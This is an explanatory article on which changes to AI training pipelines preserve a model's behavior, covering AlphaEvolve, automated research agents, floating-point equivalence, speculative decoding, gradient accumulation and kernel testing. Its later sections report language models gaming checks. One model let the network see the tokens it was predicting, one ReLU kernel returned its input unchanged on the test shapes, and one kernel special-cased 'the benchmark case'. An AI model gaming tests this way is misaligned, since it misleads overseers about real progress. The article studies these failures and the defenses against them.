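# Changes to AI training pipelines that preserve behavior and changes that alter it

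## What can be changed in a training pipeline?

A training pipeline is the software, data and settings that turn a neural network with random starting values into a working AI model. A *behavior-preserving change*, such as a faster routine for multiplying matrices, changes how the chips carry out the training computation but not its result, under a stated definition of "same result". A *behavior-altering change* changes the data, the architecture, the objective, the optimizer or its settings, and produces a different trained model.

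Changes that preserve behavior and changes that alter it can look much alike in code. Either may be a dozen edited lines, and both are often meant to produce a good model for less money. AI systems now write both kinds, sometimes with the same tool. Going through what a computer does during training helps to distinguish them.

### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. Each repetition begins with a batch, a small set of text passages from the training data. In the forward pass, the computer runs the batch through the network to predict, at each position in the text, the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A formula called the loss combines the errors in those predictions into a single number, which is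 lower when the predictions are better. The computer then works backward through the network to find the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each weight.

Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. The simplest rule moves every weight a short way against its gradient. Most large models use something closer to Adam, an optimizer that also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. With g for the gradient, and leaving out a small correction for the first steps, Adam computes

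m(t+1) = β₁·m(t) + (1 − β₁)·g(t)

v(t+1) = β₂·v(t) + (1 − β₂)·g(t)²

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·m(t+1) / (√v(t+1) + ε)

Here w is a weight, η is the learning rate (how far each step goes), β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the averages forget, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weights alone therefore do not determine what happens next, because the optimizer's memory, m and v, matters too. If "state" stands for the weights together with that memory and the step count, a whole training step fits on one line:

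**state(t+1) = F(state(t), batch(t))**

F covers everything from the forward pass to the optimizer update. A training run applies F repeatedly, each time to the state the previous step produced. The final model is the weights in the last state.

Suppose an engineer replaces F with a faster version that returns exactly the same new state for every possible state and batch. Every step then starts and ends in the same state as before, so the trained model is identical. The engineer can confirm this for runs of any length without training the model, by comparing single steps or even single operations within a step. If the engineer instead deliberately changes what F computes, say by raising β₂, the new run diverges from the original at the first update that the new value affects, and every later step starts from a different state.

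### Recipe and implementation

The *recipe* specifies what the computer should compute. It consists of the data and their order, the architecture, the objective (the loss that training is meant to reduce), the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the seed. Hyperparameters are settings, such as η and β₂, that people choose and training does not change. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. The recipe determines the first state, the sequence of batches, and F as a mathematical function.

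The *implementation* is how the hardware computes all this, and one recipe can have many implementations. At the lowest level, kernels are small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU (graphics processing unit) or similar chip. Above them, the compiler translates the researcher's code into instructions for a particular chip and decides which operations to merge and when to fetch data from memory. The implementation also includes the number format, since a chip can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or fewer with less precision. A large model needs many chips, which may each process a slice of the batch and pool their gradients, each hold some of the layers, or split a single large multiplication. None of these choices appears in the equations above. A behavior-preserving change affects only the implementation, while a behavior-altering change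 edits the recipe.

### Faster code from AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs to improve them (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user marks the blocks of code that the system may edit and supplies an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. Two Gemini models propose edits, the evaluation function scores the edited programs, and a database stores the promising ones for the models to build on in the next round.

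One target was a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini itself. A chip cannot hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, multiplies tile by tile and adds up the partial products. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the memory available and the operations around the kernel, and engineers had written a rule of thumb to pick it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scored by actual running time on Google's own AI chips, the tensor processing units or TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalized. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. (Those two figures together imply that this kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of the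 training time.)

Novikov and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve's search so that a new tiling rule could make the kernel faster without making it incorrect. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided the multiplication but not the multiplication itself, so they considered the result correct "by construction". This argument is strong for the mathematics but weaker for the last digits of the results, because different tiles can change the order of additions and chips round as they add. Whether the results still count as the same depends on how "same" is defined.

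A second target was an attention kernel. A language model uses attention to relate each token to the others. AlphaEvolve edited kernel code that the compiler had already generated and optimized. The search had more freedom, so the team needed more checks. They compared every proposed edit with the unmodified code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper reports a speedup of 32% for the kernel and 15% for the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%. This configuration was used on GPUs to serve a finished model to users, not to train one, but the same method of checking would work for training, which also uses attention.

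The third change was to hardware, in an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit to remove unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers validated the rewrite. The gain was modest because tools used later in the design process independently made the same improvement.

The three checks depended, respectively, on the multiplication that the tiling rule could not change, the unmodified attention code, and the circuit's required function, all of which already existed. Engineers call the trusted older version a *reference implementation*, and the attention team could consult theirs as often as they liked by running two short programs.

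AlphaEvolve has since become a commercial product. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, the payments company Klarna used it to double its training throughput in three weeks, testing about 6,000 candidate programs, while keeping the bit-exact reproducibility that financial regulation requires. Google and Klarna reported the speedup without independent benchmarks. Bit-exact reproducibility can mean only that the new program gives the same results every time it runs, not that those results match the old program's. InfoQ also warns that AlphaEvolve, like any such search, will exploit whatever the evaluation function doesn't measure, for example by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests don't cover.

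AlphaEvolve can change a procedure itself as well as its implementation. To find new ways of multiplying small matrices, Novikov and colleagues had it rewrite an optimization procedure that resembles a training run. The system replaced the Adam optimizer with a variant, shrank the random starting values, injected noise and added several terms to the loss. These changes were safe to accept because the team could check exactly whether the resulting algorithm multiplied matrices correctly, but no such check exists for a language model.

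### New recipes from an automated researcher

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system whose proposals were mostly recipe edits of this kind. A language model writes a batch of research ideas in plain English. A second component turns each idea into edits to an existing codebase, a scheduler finds free GPUs, and the experiment runs and produces a score. The model uses these results to write the next batch, combining ideas that worked and also trying different ones.

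The system worked on two problems. The first was in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from raw text. The goal was to train a small model of 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on held-out text as quickly as possible. During the search, every run had a fixed 25 minutes, and its score was the reciprocal of the final loss. The second problem was in post-training, which adapts an existing model. The system had to improve a 1.5-billion-weight model at mathematics within a fixed time, and the score was the highest accuracy the model reached on validation problems from MATH, a standard collection. The starting point was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favors those that score above the group's average.

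Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best pre-training recipe. The model widened parts of the network, added connections that skip layers, raised the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.00168, raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99, and evaluated a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. The recipe reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting code. The best human entry in a public contest on the original version of the task took under 2.1 minutes. In post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It did this largely by simplifying GRPO and then tuning hyperparameters. The simplification removed the terms that correct for outdated samples and limit the size of an update.

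Si and colleagues used a language model to sort the ideas into hyperparameter tuning, meaning anything achievable through existing settings, and algorithmic ideas that needed new code. The algorithmic share in post-training ran from 59% for Sonnet 4.5 to 96% for Opus 4.5. For the present purpose the two belong together, since a new learning rate leads to a different model just as a new loss does. More telling is how far apart the scores of reasonable-sounding ideas lie. Sonnet proposed all of the following and paired each with settings that had already done well in the search:

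| Idea for post-training | What it changes | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code, for comparison | – | 48.0% |
| Slightly higher reward for correct answers with more reasoning steps | Objective | 65.6% |
| Adjust the mix of easy and hard problems to recent performance | Data | 64.0% |
| Reuse high-scoring answers from earlier rounds | Data | 39.4% |
| Bonus for answers unlike the others in their group | Objective | 19.2% |

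A reader with some experience could argue for any of these ideas in advance. Only the runs showed which ones worked better, and they covered just one small model and one set of problems. Si and colleagues note that they did not test whether the best ideas carry over to larger models or other data. The top scores are also the best of about 500 post-training ideas and 800 pre-training ideas per language model, and picking the highest score from so many tries tends to overstate how good the idea is.

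The score also needed protection. Several times during early development, a model changed the attention mechanism so that the network could see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the network's predictions. The team froze the evaluation settings and forced the network to predict one token at a time during validation. In post-training, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the system could not edit. Comparing outputs with those of the old attention code would have exposed the leak immediately, but it would also have rejected every legitimate change to the architecture, because those changes alter the outputs too.

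### A speedup that could be either

Both projects report their results partly as time saved, but training time alone doesn't show whether a gain came from a better kernel or a better architecture. Either could shorten the 35.9-minute run. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule was meant to give Google the same Gemini sooner, whereas the 19.7-minute recipe produces a different small model that reaches the same loss.

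Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, describes a speedup that is hard to classify as preserving or altering behavior. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible "while still passing the same correctness checks". Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has and should not be read as a real-world training speedup, but it can be used to compare successive models on the same task.

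The phrase "correctness checks" suggests that the task requires unchanged results in some sense, but Anthropic does not say what the checks compare. If they compare each step's outputs with those of the starting code, the 52-fold figure measures behavior-preserving work, within whatever margin the checks allow. If they require only that the small model reach a good enough loss, Claude could also have gained time by altering the recipe, and the speedup would combine both kinds of change. The difference matters to anyone hoping to hand such work to an AI system and trust the outcome.

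Developers can check a behavior-preserving change by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and seeing whether they agree. This check doesn't work for a behavior-altering change, because the new model is no longer meant to agree with the old one, and disagreement doesn't indicate a fault. That leaves open what the new model should be compared with.

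## When do two versions of a training computation count as the same?

In software engineering, refactoring means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. An engineer might split a long function in two or swap a slow routine for a faster one, then run the old and new programs on the same test inputs. If any output differs, the refactoring has a bug. In *ReLESS* (2024), Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian argue that this test doesn't carry over neatly to machine learning, because it is unclear which behavior the engineer has to preserve. A training program produces a model, which is itself a program that produces predictions. An engineer could require the same training steps, the same final weights, or only equally good predictions.

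Jia and colleagues' framework allows the loosest of these standards. A refactoring may count as valid if the new model's accuracy drops by less than a threshold, which depends on the application and on how much the change improves speed, robustness or interpretability. That is reasonable for someone who needs a good image classifier, but a new learning rate could also pass, so the rule can't separate changes that preserve behavior from changes that alter it.

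### Five senses of "same"

Engineers and researchers work with at least five definitions, which run roughly from strict to loose:

- *Bitwise equality*: the two computations return the same bits on every input.
- *Equality over the reals*: the two would return the same numbers if computers calculated exactly. Their actual outputs may differ because of rounding.
- *Agreement within a tolerance*: on the inputs that somebody tried, the outputs differ by less than a set margin.
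- *Equal output distributions*: where chance plays a part, every possible output has the same probability under both computations, although any two runs may turn out differently.
- *Equal benchmark scores*: the resulting models do equally well on some set of test questions.

### Why the order of additions matters

Much of today's training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, eight digits are enough for the even numbers and nothing else. The number 257 doesn't exist in this format, so a chip that adds 1 to 256 has to round. Since 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, the usual rule for ties applies, and it picks 256. The order of additions then changes the answer:

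(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The same thing happens with numbers of a more ordinary size. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16 the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers come first, and exactly 1 if the 1.0 comes second. In the 32-bit format both orders give the same bits. But even in 32 bits, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order, and the example with 256 recurs at 16,777,216. Zhang, Ding and colleagues note in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) that chips commonly keep running totals in 32 bits even when the inputs have 16. This makes the discrepancies smaller but doesn't remove them.

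A matrix multiplication consists of many such sums, and a faster kernel is usually faster partly because it adds in a different order. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, for example, guarantees equality over the reals but not bitwise equality. Researchers write much of their training code in the PyTorch library, whose documentation states that mathematically identical computations may not give bitwise identical results (*Numerical accuracy*, 2021).

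### What one sense implies about another

Bitwise equality is the most useful sense, because a change that preserves every bit of a training step's output also preserves the final model and, under the same test conditions, the model's scores. But bitwise equality doesn't imply equality over the reals. A program that returns x and a program that returns x plus a millionth of x give the same bits for every bfloat16 number, because rounding removes the added amount. They would give different results in a more precise format.

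Two programs that are equal over the real numbers may not agree even roughly when they run on a chip. Softmax, the formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities, divides e raised to each score by the sum of all such powers. For scores of 100 and 99, a program that follows this formula literally computes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for the 32-bit format. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value. A program that first subtracts the largest score from both scores returns 0.73 and 0.27. The subtraction makes no difference over the reals because it cancels out of the fraction.

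Tolerances have the opposite weakness, because they can accept wrong formulas. PyTorch's standard comparison function accepts a number if it differs from the expected one by no more than a fixed amount plus a fraction of the expected value. For bfloat16 the defaults are 0.00001 and 1.6%, so 256 and 258 pass as equal. drisspg (2025), a developer who uses the function constantly, explains that the margins are meant only to allow for rounding error. But the function checks only the size of a difference, so a kernel that made every output 1% too large would pass in bfloat16. And if version B is within 1.6% of version A, and version C within 1.6% of B, then C may be 3% away from A, so a team that always compares the newest version with the one before can drift far from the original.

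*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives the margin from the model instead. It runs a trusted single-GPU version of the training program twice, the second time with inputs disturbed by about one rounding error, and records how much the disturbance grows in each part of the network. If the multi-GPU version differs from the trusted one by much more than that, rounding is unlikely to be the cause. The method detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training across many GPUs, and each comparison needed only one training step.

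The criterion of equal output distributions doesn't fit neatly into the order. Two programs that sample text with the same probabilities may write entirely different texts, so they would fail a comparison of those texts at any tolerance. Their benchmark scores will be equal on average over many runs but may differ in any single run.

Two models can have equal benchmark scores without being the same in any of the other senses. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly could disagree on 20 of them. When Jia and colleagues restructured a small network that reads handwritten digits, its accuracy went from 94.91% to 94.90%, while its score on their measure of robustness rose more than tenfold. Training loss, which engineers often watch for signs of trouble, is not much more sensitive. In one of the Megatron-LM bugs, the program looked up the wrong entries in the table that turns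 tokens into numbers. Jiang and colleagues found that the loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from the correct loss.

Unequal scores are also weak evidence that two training programs differ. Yuan and colleagues tested finished models on 12 hardware setups, varying only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many questions the model processed at once. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so there was no random sampling. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the setups. In 32-bit precision, the standard deviation was zero. Scores can vary this way because two candidate tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so a small numerical difference can change which one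 the model picks. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that point. Anyone who compares two training programs by a score like this has to rule out the test setup as the cause of the difference.

### Rearranging the same arithmetic

Some changes can meet the strictest standard. A training program normally stores each layer's outputs, or activations, during the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. To save memory, it can discard most of them and recompute them later. Recomputing runs the same kernels on the same numbers, so it returns the same bits as long as the kernels are deterministic and any random choices are repeated exactly. For example, some networks switch off a random selection of units at each step. If the program doesn't restore the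 random-number generator's state before recomputing, it will switch off different units the second time, and the gradient won't match the forward pass that produced the loss.

Dividing a model among several chips can change the bits, depending on how it is divided. If each chip holds a few of the layers and passes its results to the next, every sum in the forward pass stays on one chip and keeps its order. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications. In some layers, each chip computes different entries of the result, so each sum still stays on one chip. In others, each chip computes a part of every entry, and the chips then add their parts together. Zhang and colleagues show that the order of addition then depends on the number of chips. In pure bfloat16, one chip adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right would get 256, while two chips, one holding the 256 and the other holding both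 1s, would get 258. In their tests on an 8-billion-weight model, changing only the number of chips moved accuracy on the 2024 AIME by more than 4%.

Their remedy is to fix the order in advance. The chips add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, like the rounds of a knockout tournament:

((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈))

One chip can compute the whole expression, two chips can compute half each, or four chips can compute one pair each. The additions are the same in every case, so the results match bit for bit. A change that ordinarily achieves only equality over the reals can therefore achieve bitwise equality if engineers rewrite the kernels for it.

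Online softmax, which many fast attention kernels use, normally matches the safe version described above only over the reals. The safe version needs the largest score before it can start summing, so the chip has to go through the scores more than once. The online version goes through them once, keeping the largest score so far, m, and a running sum, s. When a larger score x appears, the kernel multiplies s by e^(m − x) to rescale the old terms to the new maximum, then adds 1 for the new term. With scores of 1 and 3, s begins at 1 and becomes e⁻² + 1, or about 1.135, the same sum the safe version computes. A short induction extends this to any number of scores. However, the extra multiplications introduce rounding, which can change the bits of the result.

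Equality over the reals, which counts two versions as the same if they would agree in exact arithmetic, can't detect the effects of switching to a lower-precision number format. Going from 16 bits to 8 changes the rounding but none of the formulas, and this standard ignores rounding. It would also count a version with two bits per number as the same, though that version would be useless for training. Engineers therefore have to check whether results agree within a tolerance, usually a generous one, or compare the losses of whole runs.

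### Speculative decoding

In reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO, writing the answers is slow because the model produces one token at a time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answers took 65% to 72% of each training step in its runs. Speculative decoding speeds this up with a much smaller draft model. The draft model generates a few tokens, and the large model (the target) then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token.

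*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for keeping or rejecting the draft model's tokens that preserves the target model's probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of token x under the target and q(x) its probability under the draft. The rule keeps the token if q(x) is no larger than p(x), and otherwise keeps it with probability p(x)/q(x). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) is larger than q(x), with probabilities proportional to p(x) − q(x).

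Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the target model and 0.9 and 0.1 under the draft model. The draft proposes A with probability 0.9, and the rule keeps it two times in three, so A is output with probability 0.6. The other 0.3 of the time, A is rejected and replaced with B, the only token whose probability is lower under the draft than under the target. B is also proposed directly with probability 0.1 and always kept, which brings its total to 0.4. The general proof works the same way. If a token x has probability p(x) under the target and q(x) under the draft, it is proposed and kept with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements add exactly enough to bring its total to p(x).

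The argument holds for any draft model, however poor, because a bad draft only makes generation slower. When Iso and colleagues drafted tokens from simple statistics of recurring word sequences, generation time rose from 100 to 140 seconds per step, whereas a well-trained draft model cut it to 57.

If the answers at one training step have the same distribution as before the change, then so does the next state, and so on up to the final model. The run ends with different weights than it otherwise would have, much as it would with a different seed, but those weights come from the same distribution. Iso and colleagues contrast speculative decoding with generating answers from slightly outdated weights, reusing old answers or generating in lower precision, all of which change what the model trains on. They also plotted AIME accuracy over training with and without speculative decoding and found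 that the curves overlapped closely. This offers some reassurance about their code, but AIME has so few problems that a small distortion might not show up in the curves, so the proof is much better evidence that the distribution is unchanged.

It covers only programs that follow the rule exactly. The probabilities that enter the training loss must come from the target. Iso and colleagues warn that a program that took them from the draft would optimize something else. Some methods use the model's answers from earlier passes through the data as the draft, which makes a draft model unnecessary. One of these, Spec-RL, does not strictly preserve the distribution, as *EfficientRollout* (2026) explains. Correct replacement requires q for every token in the vocabulary, which would take too much memory to store, so Spec-RL stores only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. The resulting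 error need not be small. If a program in the example above drew its replacements straight from p, A would come up 78% of the time instead of 60%.

Rounding also limits how exactly two computations can match. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) claims to recover the target's distribution only "within hardware numerics", because checking several tokens in one pass adds numbers in a different order from generating them one by one. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the two methods should produce identical text. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, compared them on a small language model in bfloat16 and got the same text in only 20 of 32 cases. A similar comparison on another model failed in all 16 cases in bfloat16 but passed in all 16 in 32 bits, which points to rounding as the cause.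 They conclude that anyone who calls speculative decoding "lossless" in bfloat16 should say which computation they are comparing it with. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) uses the word for a large reinforcement-learning run that speculative decoding made 1.7 times faster overall. That use is accurate if "lossless" means that the distributions are equal apart from rounding.

### Gradient accumulation

When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the program can use gradient accumulation, which means splitting the batch into micro-batches, processing them one after another, adding up the gradients and updating the weights once at the end. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so in exact arithmetic this should give the same update as the whole batch, but whether it does depends on how the program averages.

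Take two micro-batches, one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and one of 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The mean over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

A program that computes the mean of each micro-batch and then averages the two gets

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

In the correct version, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the incorrect version, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short micro-batch and 1/180 in the long one, so tokens in the short micro-batch count nine times as much. This changes the objective, and therefore the recipe. An engineer who turns on gradient accumulation to save memory would be training on a different loss without knowing it.

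Many engineers were doing this until October 2024. Benjamin Marie noticed that gradient accumulation raised the loss, as a researcher named Zhaofeng had already found in 2021. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, reproduced the effect for Unsloth, their library for adapting language models. They split a batch of 16 texts in different ways, and the loss rose with the number of pieces. Accumulating in 32 bits hadn't helped, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding was the cause. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, which showed that the averaging was at fault. The correct method is to count the tokens in the whole batch beforehand and divide by that number. Even then, a small difference in the final weights remained due to rounding.

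Daniel and Michael also offer a proof, for a simple case, that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. The proof in effect assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss, which means short texts have more loss per token. If the 10 tokens above had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens had a mean loss of 2.0, the true mean would be 1.9 and the faulty one would still be 1.5, so a lower loss doesn't show that the averaging is right.

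muellerzr (2024) writes in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* that the fault affected most training frameworks. One was the transformers library, whose maintainers shipped a correction within a day, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024). Users who write their own loss function can still encounter the fault. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the library still divides by the number of micro-batches unless the function takes the total token count into account. The same mistake can occur when several chips share a batch. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives the example of one chip with 900 tokens and another with 100, where averaging the two chips' means gives the wrong result.

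The two formulas agree whenever all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length would have missed the error, however tight its tolerance. Writing out both formulas and checking whether they are equal over the real numbers exposes the error in a couple of lines.

Gradient accumulation leaves the batch size unchanged, but enlarging the batch changes the training recipe, even if the model sees the same data. Suppose a single weight starts at 1, its gradient always equals its current value, and the learning rate is 0.2. Two ordinary steps take the weight to 0.8 and then to 0.64. If the program merges the two batches into one, it takes only one step, to 0.8. Doubling the learning rate to compensate brings the weight to 0.6, which is close to 0.64, but higher numerical precision would not remove the difference.

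### Enlarging a network during training

In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published Net2Net, a way to enlarge a partly trained network without losing what it has learned. To widen a layer, they copy one of its units, with all its incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights between the original and the copy. To deepen the network, they insert a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the larger network initially computes the same function as the smaller one, so the outputs just before and just after the change differ only by rounding.

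The next training step is different, however. A network with a single unit, an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 returns 1 × 1 = 1 for an input of 1. If the correct answer is 0, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, then both weights have a gradient of 1. Both fall to 0.9, and the output becomes 0.81. If we copy the unit before the step and halve the outgoing weight, each copy has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so the output is still 1. Each outgoing weight again has a gradient of 1 and falls to 0.4, but each incoming weight has a gradient of only 0.5 and falls to 0.95. The new output is 2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.76.

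The two networks computed the same function but differed after a single update. A training step depends on how the network arranges its weights as well as on the function they compute. It also uses the optimizer's memory, which has no entries for the new weights until somebody supplies them. Net2Net deliberately gives up some of the initial equality by adding a little noise to the copied units when nothing else would distinguish them, because identical units would receive identical updates and never learn different things. The purpose of enlarging a network is to let it learn what the smaller one could not, so the change alters behavior even though the larger network's first test result matches the smaller one's perfectly.

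### The strongest sense each change can meet

| Change | Strongest sense it can meet | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing activations | Bitwise equality | Deterministic kernels and the same random choices |
| Placing different layers on different chips | Bitwise equality | Every sum keeps its order |
| Splitting a matrix multiplication among chips | Bitwise equality | A fixed order of addition; otherwise equality over the reals |
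| Online softmax | Equality over the reals | – |
| Gradient accumulation | Equality over the reals | Division by the token count of the whole batch |
| Lower-precision number format | Agreement within a tolerance | A margin wide enough for the coarser rounding |
| Speculative decoding | Equal output distributions, apart from rounding | The exact rule for rejection and replacement |
| Drafting from old answers without exact replacement | Equal benchmark scores | Only a measurement can show it |
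| Function-preserving growth | Equality over the reals when the network grows; equal benchmark scores after further training | Outgoing weights divided correctly |
| Larger batch | Equal benchmark scores | Only a measurement can show it |

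## How is a faster kernel checked against the original?

Most engineers check a faster kernel with a tolerance test, which runs it and the reference implementation on the same random inputs and passes if the outputs agree within a margin. This test is quick and works on any code, but it doesn't show how the kernel behaves on untested inputs. An equivalence proof covers every input in a stated class, but it usually idealizes the chip's arithmetic or applies only to certain kinds of kernel.

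### What a tolerance test lets through

Many researchers use the tests in KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a language model must replace a PyTorch program with faster GPU code. The standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a 32-bit output if it differs from PyTorch's by at most 0.001 plus 0.1% of the expected value.

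That margin is wide when the outputs are large. Suppose one entry of a matrix multiplication is a sum of 8,192 products. With inputs between 0 and 1, each product averages 1/4, so the sum is about 2,048 and the margin is

0.001 + 0.001 × 2,048 ≈ 2.05

A kernel that stops one step early, omitting the last product, is wrong by at most 1, so it passes every time. Tightening the margin wouldn't help in bfloat16, because just above 2,048 the format can represent only every sixteenth whole number. If rounding leaves one correct kernel with a total slightly below 2,056 and another with one slightly above, the first returns 2,048 and the second 2,064. A margin that accepts both will also accept a sum with several products missing.

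A much larger error can pass if the test inputs never reach the values where it matters. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that passed KernelBench's test. The program takes the smallest value across 16 channels at each position, adds up a column of these minima, and applies GELU, which returns almost 0 for strongly negative inputs and almost the input itself for large positive ones. The threads add up the column by merging their partial sums in pairs, which halves the number of sums in each round. The faulty kernel stops one round early, with 64 partial sums left, and its final stage reads only 32 of them, so half the column is missing from the total.

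With the benchmark's inputs, half a column usually adds up to between −10 and −4. If the true sum is −8 and the kernel computes −4, GELU returns roughly 0 and −0.0001, so almost none of the error remains. With other inputs, the true sum might be 2 and the kernel's sum 1, and GELU would return 1.95 and 0.84. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 outputs under the benchmark's inputs. The largest error was 0.0005, a twentieth of the 0.01 that the test allowed.

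Language models also write kernels that give correct answers on the test inputs but on few others. ReLU, a simple neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged if it has the same shape as the test input. None of the test inputs was negative, so the answers were right, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found a kernel in their own results that had scored a 283-fold speedup after writing only 0.3% of its output. Such a kernel can pass if the rest of the output memory still holds the right answer from an earlier run.

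KernelBench-Verified reruns every kernel on the standard inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs caught most of the shortcuts that return the input unchanged. Under the new protocol, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Wrong kernels explain only a small part of that fall. The protocol also sped up the PyTorch baseline by switching on TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA chips multiply 32-bit matrices faster by rounding the inputs. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the extra inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both together affected another 2.4%. GPT-5.5 still wrote at least one correct kernel in five attempts for 98.4% of the problems.

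The four sets of inputs did not catch every exploit. Two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, and human reviewers confirmed that four of these kernels exploited the test inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept the input shapes fixed because engineers have good reasons to write a kernel for just one size. A test that varied only the shapes would have missed the false ReLU, which switches to correct code when the shape changes.

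Kernels meant for several sizes need tests at several sizes. A GPU typically handles a long row of numbers in blocks of fixed length and has to ignore the unused places at the end of the last block. If the row fills its blocks exactly, a mistake in this step has no effect. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that a group of softmax and similar kernels with this kind of error passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at sizes near a block boundary. Across a small collection of 24 kernels, a wider range of tests caught all nine faulty ones that had passed the benchmark's check and flagged none of the 15 correct ones.

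*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) examined what happens when a search selects kernels by their test results. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised kernels for Apple's GPUs. In each round, the new version replaced the old one if it stayed correct and ran faster on a fixed set of configurations, such as particular sizes or number systems. Gallego then tested each final kernel once on a configuration the search had never measured. Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster, 16 did not keep the improvement on the new configuration.

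Fourteen of these 16 kernels still gave correct answers and only lost their speedup. In one task, Opus 4.7 wrote a special path for polynomials of degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The kernel was 8.14 times faster than the starting code at degree 2 but 10% slower at degree 3. There was nothing questionable about two of the 14 kernels, because the starting code already ran about as fast as the chip allowed on the new configuration.

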